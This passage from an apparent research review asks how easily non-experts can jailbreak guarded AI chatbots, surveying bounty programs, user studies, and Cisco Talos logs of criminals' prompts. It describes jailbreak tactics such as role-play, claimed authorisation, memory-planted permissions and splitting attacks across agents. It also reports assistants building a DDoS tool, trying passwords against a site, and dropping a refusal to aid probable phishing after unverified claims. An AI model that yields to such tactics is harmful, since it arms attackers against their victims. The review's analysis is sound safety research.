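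The red-teamers had more trouble in a smaller experiment in the same paper. Li and colleagues used a technique called RMU to try to erase dangerous biological knowledge from a model, then asked the red-teamers to recover answers to 43 questions. The red-teamers struggled to do this in 30 minutes because they had no technical experience in biosecurity, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped after 240 hours in total. The red-teamers recovered 51.2 percent of the answers, compared with 25.6 percent for the six automated attacks combined.

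Successful submissions in this experiment took an average of 20.5 minutes. Attackers recovered answers to 22 of the 43 questions (51.2 percent), so the successful submissions account for less than eight of the 240 hours. Most of the rest presumably went on failed attempts. Dividing all 240 hours by 22 gives about 11 hours per recovered answer, a fairer estimate of how long it takes to find a working attack. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers need experience in the field itself to recover highly technical knowledge. If so, practice at jailbreaking can only partly make up for a lack of experience in biology.

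Li and colleagues published 537 successful conversations, containing 2,912 prompts, after removing sensitive material. They labelled each conversation with the main tactic the red-teamer used. Other people could learn from this collection, but each conversation targeted one request, so the collection is closer to a set of worked examples than to a universal jailbreak.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

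An attack success rate is the share of test requests for which an attack obtains an answer that somebody, or some program, judges to be harmful. Nguyen and colleagues showed how much depends on the judge. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using the same 50 requests each time, and scored the answers in three ways:

- Keyword matching counts any answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
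- A classifier, which other researchers had trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, gives each answer a risk score.
- A language model, Qwen3-30B, rates whether the answer refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is.

Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 96.0 percent of cases according to keyword matching, 62.7 percent according to the classifier and 2.7 percent according to Qwen3. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it. Someone who saw only the 96 percent figure might conclude that a translation website is enough to jailbreak these models.

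Results from different papers are hard to combine because judges disagree. Chu and colleagues tested GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm) on the 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, as did Nguyen and colleagues.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Chu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues, keywords | Nguyen and colleagues, classifier | Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
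| GCG | 87% | 90% | 36% | 34% |
| PAIR | 76% | 96% | 44% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 98% | 100% | 4% | 64% |

AutoDAN succeeds almost every time when scored by keyword matching, but almost never when scored by the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues can't tell which judge is most accurate without people independently labelling the individual answers. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge each answer on three aspects and checked the method against human labels, but they used different questions and settings, so their column doesn't show which of Nguyen and colleagues' judges is most accurate.

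The number of attempts matters too. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of working at least once in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

An attack that succeeds once in a hundred tries has about a 60 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared two attacks on Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request beat DeepInception, which wraps it in layers of fiction, by 32 percentage points when the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers and DeepInception only one. When each could draw at most five, it trailed DeepInception by 50 points. The new limit also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the number of answers doesn't fully explain the reversal.

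Nguyen and colleagues also ran an experiment that required no jailbreak. Llama 2 had given no harmful answers when asked each of the 50 plain requests once. The researchers then asked for 100 answers to each request, with the wording unchanged, and Qwen3 classified at least one answer as harmful for half of the requests. Repetition seems to have worked in place of a clever prompt. But choosing the best of 100 answers also gives Qwen3 more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. Some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject, so a layperson would have to read through them and recognise the useful one. On a hosted service that logs blocked requests, asking for the same forbidden thing 100 times could also get the user banned.

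Interpreting an attack's success rate also requires knowing how often the model answers the same questions without the attack. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 3 answered 39 percent of their 160 forbidden questions when asked directly. With AIM, a role-play prompt that was popular on a jailbreak-sharing website, the rate fell to 0 percent, probably because the model's training had taught it to reject that prompt whatever question came with it.

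Even a well-measured success rate doesn't show how much work an attack took. An attack that succeeds after trying 128,000 strings counts the same as one that succeeds with a prompt copied in a few seconds. For a few well-defended systems, testers have directly estimated the hours an attack takes.

### Expert hours against guarded systems

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people, including experienced red-teamers, to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind prototype classifiers. They recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted 183 active participants over two months. From activity logs and participants' own reports, Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in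 total (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, and nobody answered more than six in similar detail. One report looked like a success, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic could fix the error, but faults like this in the surrounding software may let an attacker get past a good classifier. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical as a product, so the result may overstate how hard it was to break a usable system of the time.

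In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entry borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000 in prizes.

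These participants were probably more capable than a random group of visitors. Anthropic counted 339 participants, and its chart shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that the count excludes anyone who didn't pass it. The challenge therefore doesn't give a reliable failure rate for laypeople.

The single universal jailbreak found in the challenge doesn't show that the public system was weaker than the prototype. It was the only one found in about 8,400 hours of work across the bounty and the challenge, and the challenge accounted for 44 percent of those hours. If both systems had been equally hard to break, the jailbreak would have had a 44 percent chance of turning up in the challenge.

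A total of thousands of hours also includes everyone who failed, so it far exceeds the time a successful attacker needs. It is a reasonable guide to how many hours a company must pay for if it doesn't know in advance who will succeed. The winning team had at most a week. In Cunningham and colleagues' later tests, successful searches averaged about three days of full-time work against the older classifiers and two and a half weeks against the newer design.

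Anthropic said the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the classifiers. However, a real attacker wouldn't have to stop after seven days.

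The successful participants used the same broad types of technique as amateurs, including ciphers, role-play and innocent substitutes for dangerous words. Most of the skill seems to have gone into finding a combination that the classifiers missed and keeping the answers detailed enough to pass.

Later tests suggest that jailbreaks have become harder to find at the companies with the strongest safeguards. Besides the HackerOne participants, the AI Security Institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI all attacked versions of Cunningham and colleagues' system. The institute also took longer to break the later of two systems released six months apart, although the faster break involved a flaw that was already public. The improvement is uneven, since FAR.AI could still break two leading models with little effort in 2026. The Claude Fable 5 bypass adds little evidence, because Anthropic classed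 it as minor.

Developers also pay attention to jailbreaks that people find without any effort. In a May 2025 update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic moved its invited testers on to the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and began accepting reports from people who had come across universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or public forums. Someone who reports a forum post may have no skill at jailbreaking, but anyone else could have copied the same post.

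### Cisco's five turns

In July 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published a finding that seems hard to reconcile with all those hours. Constantin (2026) recounts in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that researchers at the technology company Cisco got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions.

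The finding is difficult to interpret without knowing which model versions and safeguards the researchers faced. Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, names the three chatbots but not their versions or the safeguards in force. Cisco doesn't appear to have published a separate report on the biological test. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. At least some users were therefore running into strict biological safeguards, and the significance of the finding depends heavily on whether Cisco's researchers had to get past the same ones.

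Five turns may also have achieved much less than a universal jailbreak. Information about biological weapons can mean anything from their history to a laboratory procedure. One such answer is a narrow success, whereas Anthropic's participants had to find a method that produced detailed answers to eight or ten different questions.

Cisco did publish a general report two months earlier, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), which tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in longer conversations. Conley and Chang say their results measure the base models and don't show how a finished product behaves with its system prompts and content filters. The report is therefore mainly evidence about refusal training, while Anthropic's tests measure refusal training and classifiers together.

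In the longer conversations, success rates ranged from 7.89 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The 88 percent peak in Constantin's headline is probably the Grok figure. If so, it comes from a model that was not among the three chatbots in the biological test, and it covers requests of every kind. The single prompts most often obtained hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so many of the successes in Cisco's data have little to do with weapons.

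The report shows that models that do well on single prompts can do worse in longer conversations. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19 to 11.16 percent, and the rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74 to 24.68 percent. The rates for Amazon's three models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points. Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly because they were difficult for the models, so none of these rates estimates how often ordinary users succeed.

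Their figures also suggest that an attacker's choice of model matters more than the choice of strategy. Averaged over all 15 models, role-play was the most successful strategy at 29.89 percent and Crescendo the least successful at 20.04 percent. Within each strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was 80 to 89 percentage points. A layperson may gain more by switching to a more vulnerable chatbot than by learning a better technique, provided that the chatbot is capable enough to help.

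### Do stronger defences widen the gap?

Chu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether better defences favour experts, because the study used the same questions and judge for every model. On GPT-3.5, pasting AIM, a prompt that any layperson could find, worked for 99 percent of questions. LAA, a research attack that refines a ready-made prompt by random search, worked for 100 percent, so expertise added almost nothing. Llama 3's training cut AIM's success rate to 0 percent, but LAA still worked for 88 percent of questions.

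Adding a filter can narrow the gap again. PromptGuard, one of eight further defences that Chu and colleagues tried, could cut LAA's success rate to 0 percent as well. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, whose prompts are more varied and read more naturally, still worked more than 15 percent of the time with all eight defences in place. The attacks that survived layered defences in this study need code and a second model, so most laypeople could not use them unless somebody packaged them in a ready-made tool.

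Experts are probably much better than laypeople at discovering jailbreaks for the best-guarded commercial systems. Skilled people need days or weeks to find a universal jailbreak for these systems, when they find one at all, and people without their practice would be unlikely to do nearly as well. The size of the gap is unknown because none of these tests measured a group of laypeople on the same task. The gap would close if a defence became so strong that experts failed too.

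Stronger defences may make attacks harder to copy as well as harder to find, though the effect on copying is less clear. In Anthropic's public challenge, only one of the four entries that passed every question met the standard for a universal jailbreak. Another, judged borderline, needed substantial changes for some questions, and the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. A layperson who wanted that answer would not have had those parts to supply. The universal entry did not have this limitation. Anthropic offered $20,000 for it, less than the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical novice. This suggests that some laypeople could afford to buy a jailbreak they had little chance of finding, although the market price may differ from the prize.

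## How do people without expertise fare when they try?

Researchers have rarely watched untrained people try to jailbreak a model. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most detailed studies, but its participants targeted GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Evidence about newer systems comes mainly from criminals, some of whom have left logs of their conversations with AI coding assistants where security researchers could find them.

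### One request to GPT-3.5

Yu and colleagues recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, all of whom had used ChatGPT. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers balanced the sample between 46 "novices", who rated themselves 5 or lower, and 46 "experts", who rated themselves 6 or higher. Nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25, and nobody was over 45.

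All participants tried to get GPT-3.5 to help create a believable fake news story, in as much detail as possible. The researchers explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples. Participants could try as often as they liked, and they all received a $15 gift card at the end. They had to start a new conversation for each attempt, which ruled out gradual attacks such as Crescendo. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help write their prompts, but this made no statistically significant difference to the best answers they got.

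Human annotators scored each answer 0 if it was a refusal, 1 if it had no useful information, 2 if it was general and 3 if it was detailed. Yu and colleagues then compared participants by their highest score and their total score.

Of the 46 novices, 39 asked directly for the fake story, often as their first move, and so did 11 of the experts. GPT-3.5 refused every time. Next, 21 of the novices made small changes, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, and those attempts also failed. Participants did better once they gave the model a reason to help. Some novices presented the fake story as a way to protect somebody, an approach that Yu and colleagues had not seen in the 448 jailbreak prompts they had collected online. Everyone who used it got at least one detailed answer, but Yu and colleagues don't report how many people used it.

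Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks that were already circulating, often reusing the same key phrases and the names of characters such as DAN, short for Do Anything Now. The novices' prompts were more varied, possibly because they had seen fewer examples to imitate. The experts still tended to have higher best scores and higher totals, and some novices got nothing but refusals.

Yu and colleagues conclude from their analysis that prior knowledge had an effect, although they write in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs". Some novices and some experts did succeed, but the phrase suggests that expertise made no difference. The size of the effect is unclear because they don't report how many novices failed completely or give a significance test comparing novices with experts.

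The experts' expertise was also limited. They rated themselves, and few gave themselves a score of 8 or more. The study therefore mostly compares people who knew little about jailbreaking with people who knew something about it, and neither group resembles the professionals who spend days attacking a guarded system. Part of the experts' advantage may have come from remembering other people's prompts. If so, the study provides some indirect evidence about copying, since people with modest knowledge seem to have gained from it. However, most of the jailbreaks they copied came from hobbyists' forums, not from researchers.

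Success also took some persistence. Yu and colleagues later reused 766 failed prompts from the study in another experiment, an average of more than eight per participant. Novices in the study could fail that often without risking a ban.

After the experiment, one participant suggested starting with a harmless question and moving gradually towards the forbidden one. Yu and colleagues tried this briefly and found that GPT-3.5 began refusing about halfway through. Microsoft's researchers got much the same idea to work in their Crescendo attack. The participant may have been a novice or an expert, but in either case thinking of the attack was not enough to make it succeed.

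### What a mild task can show

Fake news was probably one of the easier things to get a model to produce. Before the user study, Yu and colleagues had tested the prompts from their online collection on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, using questions from six categories of forbidden content. They divided the prompts into five types, such as role-play and disguised intent, and with every type the models refused questions in the misinformation category least often.

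| Category of question | Share of answers that were not refusals, by type of prompt |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 31–40% |
| Malware | 26–33% |
| Sensitive information | 21–28% |
| Harmful instructions | 17–27% |
| Hate speech | 12–27% |
| Explicit content | 4–16% |

The novices in the user study attacked GPT-3.5 on the subject where it was weakest, and GPT-3.5 resisted the prompts less well than GPT-4 did. They needed an answer to only one question and could judge whether the resulting story was believable, whereas a non-expert who wants a laboratory procedure could not judge whether it was correct.

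The study shows that some people who knew little about jailbreaking could, without seeing an example, disguise a mild request well enough to get past the model's defences, which were fairly weak at the time. It gives no basis for estimating how many people could do so now, or how many could have got help with a weapon then.

A more recent laboratory experiment offers weak evidence that novices still find ways around refusals by trial and error. In *Jailbreaking Generative AI* (2025), novices tried to build the components of a phishing attack, which tricks people into giving away passwords or other private information. Everyone with an AI system finished the task, compared with 20 percent of those with only the internet, and some participants reworded their requests to get past the safety filters. But the experiment mainly tested how much AI helps with phishing. The difference between 100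 and 20 percent includes help that required no jailbreaking, so it is a poor measure of the novices' skill at jailbreaking.

### Lay questions and biased answers

*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) does not measure whether everyday users' intuitive strategies are as effective as experts' technical ones at getting biased answers from chatbots. Penn State's press release about the paper, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, nevertheless claims that the intuitive strategies were "just as effective."

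Guo and colleagues studied the entries to a competition that Penn State held in autumn 2023. Students and staff had three weeks to find prompts that made an AI tool give biased responses, with a top prize of $1,000. The 52 entrants submitted 75 prompts, about three-quarters of them for ChatGPT. Each entry came with a screenshot of a single response, which could have been a fluke, so Guo and colleagues tested whether the bias would recur.

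Guo and colleagues left out nine entries, mainly because of low quality, and tested the other 66 on nine models. They turned 35 of these into a choice between two options, for example whether "he" in an ambiguous sentence was the doctor or the nurse, and had each model make each choice 20 times. The other 31 stayed open-ended, such as a request for a story, and a language model judged whether the answers were biased. By their standard, 53 of the 66 prompts (80.3 percent) were reproducible.

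That standard was lenient. An open request counted as reproducible if any of the nine models gave even one biased answer. A choice between two options counted if any one model picked the same option at least 15 times in 20 runs (a gap of more than 40 percentage points). A model choosing at random with equal odds would pass that test about 4 percent of the time, and at least one of nine such models would pass it for about 32 percent of the prompts. The actual rate is far higher, so many of the biases are probably real, but the 80 percent figure doesn't mean that a typical model showed the bias on most attempts.

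The figure also doesn't compare laypeople with experts, because Guo and colleagues tested only the competition entries. Instead, they compared the kinds of strategy each group uses. They identified seven strategies by interviewing nine entrants, and four of these also appear in experts' attacks: role-play, hypothetical scenarios, false information and a claimed research purpose. The other three relied on the entrant's knowledge of society, such as which groups the training data might leave out. At least five of the nine interviewees worked or studied in computing-related fields, so they weren't all laypeople in the usual sense. However, none needed technical skill for these strategies.

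Even a fair comparison on bias would reveal little about jailbreaking for dangerous instructions, because people can expose bias with ordinary requests that no safeguard blocks. One entrant asked ChatGPT to write ten love stories and found that none involved a gay couple. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions, by contrast, has to overcome a refusal first. Some entrants did run into safeguards, and one reported getting past them by presenting a request as scholarly research, but a prompt didn't have to get past a safeguard to count as a success.

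The competition also rewarded knowledge of the subject being asked about. One entrant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about familiar subjects and looked for one-sided answers. Someone who asks for instructions for a weapon usually does so because they lack that knowledge.

### Who is "anyone"?

In *Anyone Can Jailbreak*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2025) say they investigate how non-experts reliably get past safety measures, but they report no experiment with non-experts. They devised and ran the prompts themselves, so the claim in the title rests on how simple the prompts look.

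The researchers tested two attacks on text models. One hides a harmful request among harmless ones and asks the model to connect them. The other is a template in which the user poses as a novelist who needs realistic technical detail. They compared both attacks with Crescendo on 15 tasks from the Crescendo paper. Some tasks involved illegal activities or violence, while others involved milder material such as profanity.

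| Model | Hidden request, successes out of 15 | Novelist template, successes out of 15 | Crescendo, successes out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Mistral | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

With only 15 tasks, small differences mean very little. Still, the hidden request did better than Crescendo on every model, which suggests that an attack didn't have to be elaborate to work on the models of 2025. This doesn't show that laypeople would have found the attack, because Mustafa and colleagues first tried several proportions of harmless to harmful material and kept the one that worked best. A layperson would have had to do the same search or learn the result from somebody else.

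The novelist template is better evidence of whether laypeople can copy a jailbreak, because the user only has to fill in a topic. It succeeded on all 15 tasks with Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3 but on none with Claude Sonnet 4. A layperson who had the template and could choose any chatbot would probably have succeeded.

*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) comes a little closer to testing the claim, because its annotators judged whether a non-expert could have written a given prompt. But "non-expert" there means somebody without specialised knowledge of the prompt's subject, such as healthcare or finance, whatever their skill with AI models. The annotators were also judging finished prompts, and people can easily believe they could have written a sentence that they would not have thought of when they needed it.

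### What criminals type

In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, described a collection of prompt logs from people using AI for hacking, fraud and security research. Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave these logs on the machines where they run. The logs usefully complement experiments because the people in them had real goals and were using commercial products.

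The most common approach Talos found was to claim to own the system under attack or have permission to test it. Other people said they were taking part in a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag contest, in which hackers practise on targets set up for the purpose. Some split a risky job into small pieces and spread them over several sessions. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate trickery, and reported that the model usually complied, whichever product the person was using.

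One of the least skilled people in the logs was building a tool for distributed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic from many machines. This person apparently knew little about programming and began by claiming to be testing protection for a home network. After some discussion, the assistant built the tool. Later messages suggested that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions, presumably without their owners' knowledge. The assistant then objected repeatedly, while the user insisted that the televisions were only virtual machines. By then the basic tool existed, but each further repair meant another argument.

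A Spanish-speaking hacker set up an AI agent to find weaknesses in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram, in order to steal cryptocurrency. The first model refused, and the hacker spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an "uncensored" model, one without the usual refusals, which did the work readily. In at least one case the agent copied an application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. The hacker didn't need to jailbreak the first model because a sufficiently capable model without safeguards was available.

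Some of the other methods in the logs took more thought. A fraudster who was probably Russian-speaking wrote a claim of authorisation into the assistant's permanent memory, so that it applied to every later session. The operators of a hacking system called Hephaestus divided each attack among more than a dozen specialised AI agents and described the tasks in neutral language, so that no single agent had a task that looked like a complete attack. Talos found almost no sign that the agents refused. Neither method needs mathematics or secret knowledge, but the Hephaestus operators had to plan a large system around the models' weaknesses, which is much harder than claiming permission.

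The detailed cases also show more resistance than Talos suggests in its summary, where it says the safeguards accomplished little even when they engaged. Some inexperienced bug hunters were often refused help and asked to prove that they had permission. An assistant refused to help a Brazilian user run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and also declined to make a form for stealing login details. In other conversations, though, the assistant tried passwords against a site after the same user simply claimed to own it.

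A claim could also reverse a refusal after the assistant had correctly identified the problem. A man running a bulk-mail operation wanted to send millions of people a notice about accounts they had probably never opened. The assistant refused, calling this close to phishing. He then claimed that the addresses came from a website he used to run, and the assistant accepted this and made up an innocent explanation for file names that suggested otherwise. This inconsistency favours persistent users, who can rephrase a claim until one version works.

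### How far to trust the logs

Talos could read these logs because hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, Nick Biasini, a senior member of the group, told Axios for *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The logs are therefore likely to leave out more careful hackers, who may use more sophisticated jailbreaks, and this would make jailbreaks look simpler than they are across all hackers. People who gave up after the first refusal are probably underrepresented too, since they would have had less reason to build the projects that Talos later found. Their absence would make jailbreaks look more successful than they are.

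Talos doesn't say how many logs or people it studied, so its statement that most of the people could persuade the models can't be turned into a success rate. Cisco sells security products, so it could benefit from Biasini's advice, given to Axios, that companies shouldn't trust the models' safeguards and should build their own. But Talos reports the refusals in some detail even though they weaken its main message, which makes the individual cases more believable than the summary.

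The findings may not apply to other kinds of harm. Security professionals attack systems with permission every day, and a coding assistant that refused all their requests would be of little use to them, a difficulty Biasini acknowledged. A claim of permission is much less plausible from someone trying to make a nerve agent, so developers can block such requests more strictly. The logs are evidence about cyberattacks, where simple claims often get through, but weak evidence about biological or chemical weapons.

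### Two accounts of how much skill matters

According to Talos, a person's existing skill largely determines what they can do with AI. Experienced hackers in the logs built systems to find large numbers of unknown software flaws. Beginners produced tools that technically worked but did little, and couldn't improve them. The Brazilian user, whom Talos judged a junior or intermediate security practitioner, got the assistant to build a password-guessing tool that made about 1.9 million guesses without a successful login.

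Anthropic's investigators reached what looks like the opposite conclusion two months earlier. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The investigators gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The correlation between users' technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared).

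The two findings are compatible because Talos was judging how well people's projects worked, while Guru and colleagues' score measures how worrying a case is. They say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. An unskilled user who asks Claude to help spread through a company's network can score highly and still fail to get past the first machine.

The low correlation may also reflect which accounts were in the sample. All 832 users had done enough to get banned and had left enough detail for investigators to classify their techniques. People who achieved nothing would rarely appear, and leaving them out tends to weaken any relationship between skill and results. Skill is also harder to judge when the model writes most of the code. Guru and colleagues argue that the main difference is now in "orchestration", or how well a user connects AI agents and tools into a system that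 can carry out an attack by itself. But building such a system surely takes technical skill too, even if it isn't the kind investigators usually look for.

The accounts' use of Claude fits Talos's description of beginners who don't get very far with their tools. Of the 832 users, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network. But the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 34 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, and more low- and mid-skilled users were asking for help with live attacks. Guru and colleagues caution that better detection may explain part of the increase.

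Anthropic has its own interest in the subject, since a study of banned accounts also advertises its ability to find and ban people. The study covers what users did with Claude, so it adds little to Talos's evidence about what people typed to get past a refusal.

Both studies assess skill in hacking, not in attacking AI models. For example, Talos rated the bulk-mail operator as intermediate to advanced at running mail systems and as a novice or intermediate programmer, but neither rating measures how practised he was at talking an assistant out of its objections. Some of the "novices" in the logs may have spent months doing little else. The logs show that people with limited programming skill can get malicious code out of a coding assistant, usually without a complex prompt, but not how well someone would do on a first attempt.

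### The experiment that seems to be missing

Laypeople can invent simple jailbreaks, as the novices in Yu and colleagues' study did, and simple jailbreaks often work, at least against older chatbots and coding assistants. Neither finding shows that laypeople can reproduce the jailbreaks that experts devise for systems that resist simple ones, because the novices had no expert jailbreak to use and most of the criminals in Talos's logs didn't need one.

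A direct test would give three groups of untrained people the same questions, all of which a guarded model refuses to answer. One group would also get a finished expert jailbreak, another would get only a written description of the method, and the third would get no help. Comparing the groups would show whether people can reinvent a jailbreak or only copy one, and changing the safeguards halfway through would show who could adapt. No such trial has turned up among research papers from 2025 and 2026, although a developer or a government institute could have run one without publishing it.

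Anthropic's bug bounty didn't establish how well people without expertise do at jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were new to jailbreaking, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and most of the people they invited had prior experience. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the results couldn't show how much that experience helped in finding one. The bounty also tested only whether participants could find jailbreaks, not whether they could replicate existing ones.

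A trial with laypeople could use the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, some of which came from expert testers at the British and American government institutes. All 28 work as fixed templates, so many laypeople could probably use the simpler ones. It is less certain that they could handle the ciphers, notice when an encoded answer had gone wrong, or know what to do after an unexpected refusal, because the researchers had already worked out those steps in the study.

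Small changes to a copied prompt can make it much less effective. Yu and colleagues altered AIM, a popular role-play prompt, one part at a time and tested each version on requests for misinformation. Renaming the character the model was told to play made little difference. Removing either the emphasis on the character's lack of morals or the instruction never to refuse cut the success rate by almost half. A layperson can paste the whole prompt without knowing this, but could easily remove a part that made it effective when shortening it or repairing it after a patch.

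FAR.AI's tests give a rough idea of how much expert judgement helps. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), experts and a computer program built jailbreaks from the same collection of simple techniques, with the program combining them at random. The experts' combinations had a higher average success rate on every model. The experts relied on a few techniques that worked, whereas the random combinations included many techniques that added nothing or made the attack worse.

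The comparison included no human novices, who, unlike a random program, might learn from failures or read about which techniques work. But on the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, the random attacks and the expert ones tended to succeed in the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and subject. The experts were exploiting the same weaknesses more efficiently. On a poorly guarded model, then, a layperson with the right components and plenty of attempts might get much of what an expert would, but more slowly.

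## How do expert attacks reach everyday users, and how long do they keep working?

Expert attacks can reach everyday users by four main routes. Researchers publish attacks in papers, often with code. Hobbyists post prompts on forums and chat servers. Sellers offer jailbreaks as prompts, tools or services, sometimes without revealing how they work. And because anyone can modify an open-weight model, one person can remove its safeguards and share a version that needs no jailbreak. How far an attack spreads and how long it keeps working depend heavily on the route.

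### Papers and released code

Papers are usually free to read, as is any code the researchers release. The other requirements depend on the attack. Running GCG requires setting up research software on a powerful graphics processor, whereas using a role-play prompt may only require copying an example from the paper.

There is little evidence that ordinary users or criminals send optimised strings to chatbots. Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the hackers' logs it examined. Creo and colleagues found that toxic messages hardly differed in improbability from normal ones, whereas a GCG string would be extremely improbable. But a few such strings would barely have changed their results, and a filter for toxic language could easily have missed them.

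Researchers noticed a similar absence in other areas of security, where academics had long used gradients to fool machine-learning systems such as malware detectors. The position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, compared that research with industry practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify any attacker who had computed gradients for a real attack.

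*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as "real-world", mainly from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. One problem it identifies is that some of these attacks were the work of academics with no malicious intent, so it is unclear who else would want to carry them out.

The finding about gradients applies only partly to chatbots. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains that a real attacker can't see a network intrusion detector's gradients, and that outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query the detector. Outsiders can't see a closed chatbot's gradients either, but anyone can query it thousands of times.

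An attacker who can send queries can automate the search for attacks without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a version of GCG that tries random changes and keeps the best one. So real attackers who don't use gradients aren't necessarily ignoring research. They may be using simpler methods from the same papers or methods they worked out themselves, and it would rarely be possible to tell which from a log of prompts.

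Publishing jailbreaks also helps defenders. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tests models with widely shared jailbreaks and reports how much worse the models do than on its standard safety test. Before releasing a model, a developer can use a test like this to check whether known attacks work on it.

### The hobbyists in between

Many people who share jailbreaks are neither professional researchers nor complete beginners. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who deliberately got language models to misbehave (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). Some were professors or engineers at companies such as Microsoft and Google. Others included an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

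Most early jailbreaks appeared on public social media, and a few especially active people collected them in code repositories and on Twitter. These collections became references for anyone interested in jailbreaking, including model developers, who urgently needed people who could find flaws.

Inie and colleagues sorted the interviewees' methods into 12 strategies and 35 techniques. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, describes the five groups these strategies fall into. People changed the language or format of a request, used persuasion, placed the model in an imagined world with different rules, presented the request as fiction, or exploited the way models work, for example by asking for the same answer again. None of these methods requires mathematics, although some take practice.

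Many interviewees described their craft as alchemy or magic, since they often didn't know why a prompt worked. Someone who copies a prompt from them therefore gets no explanation that would help repair it after a patch.

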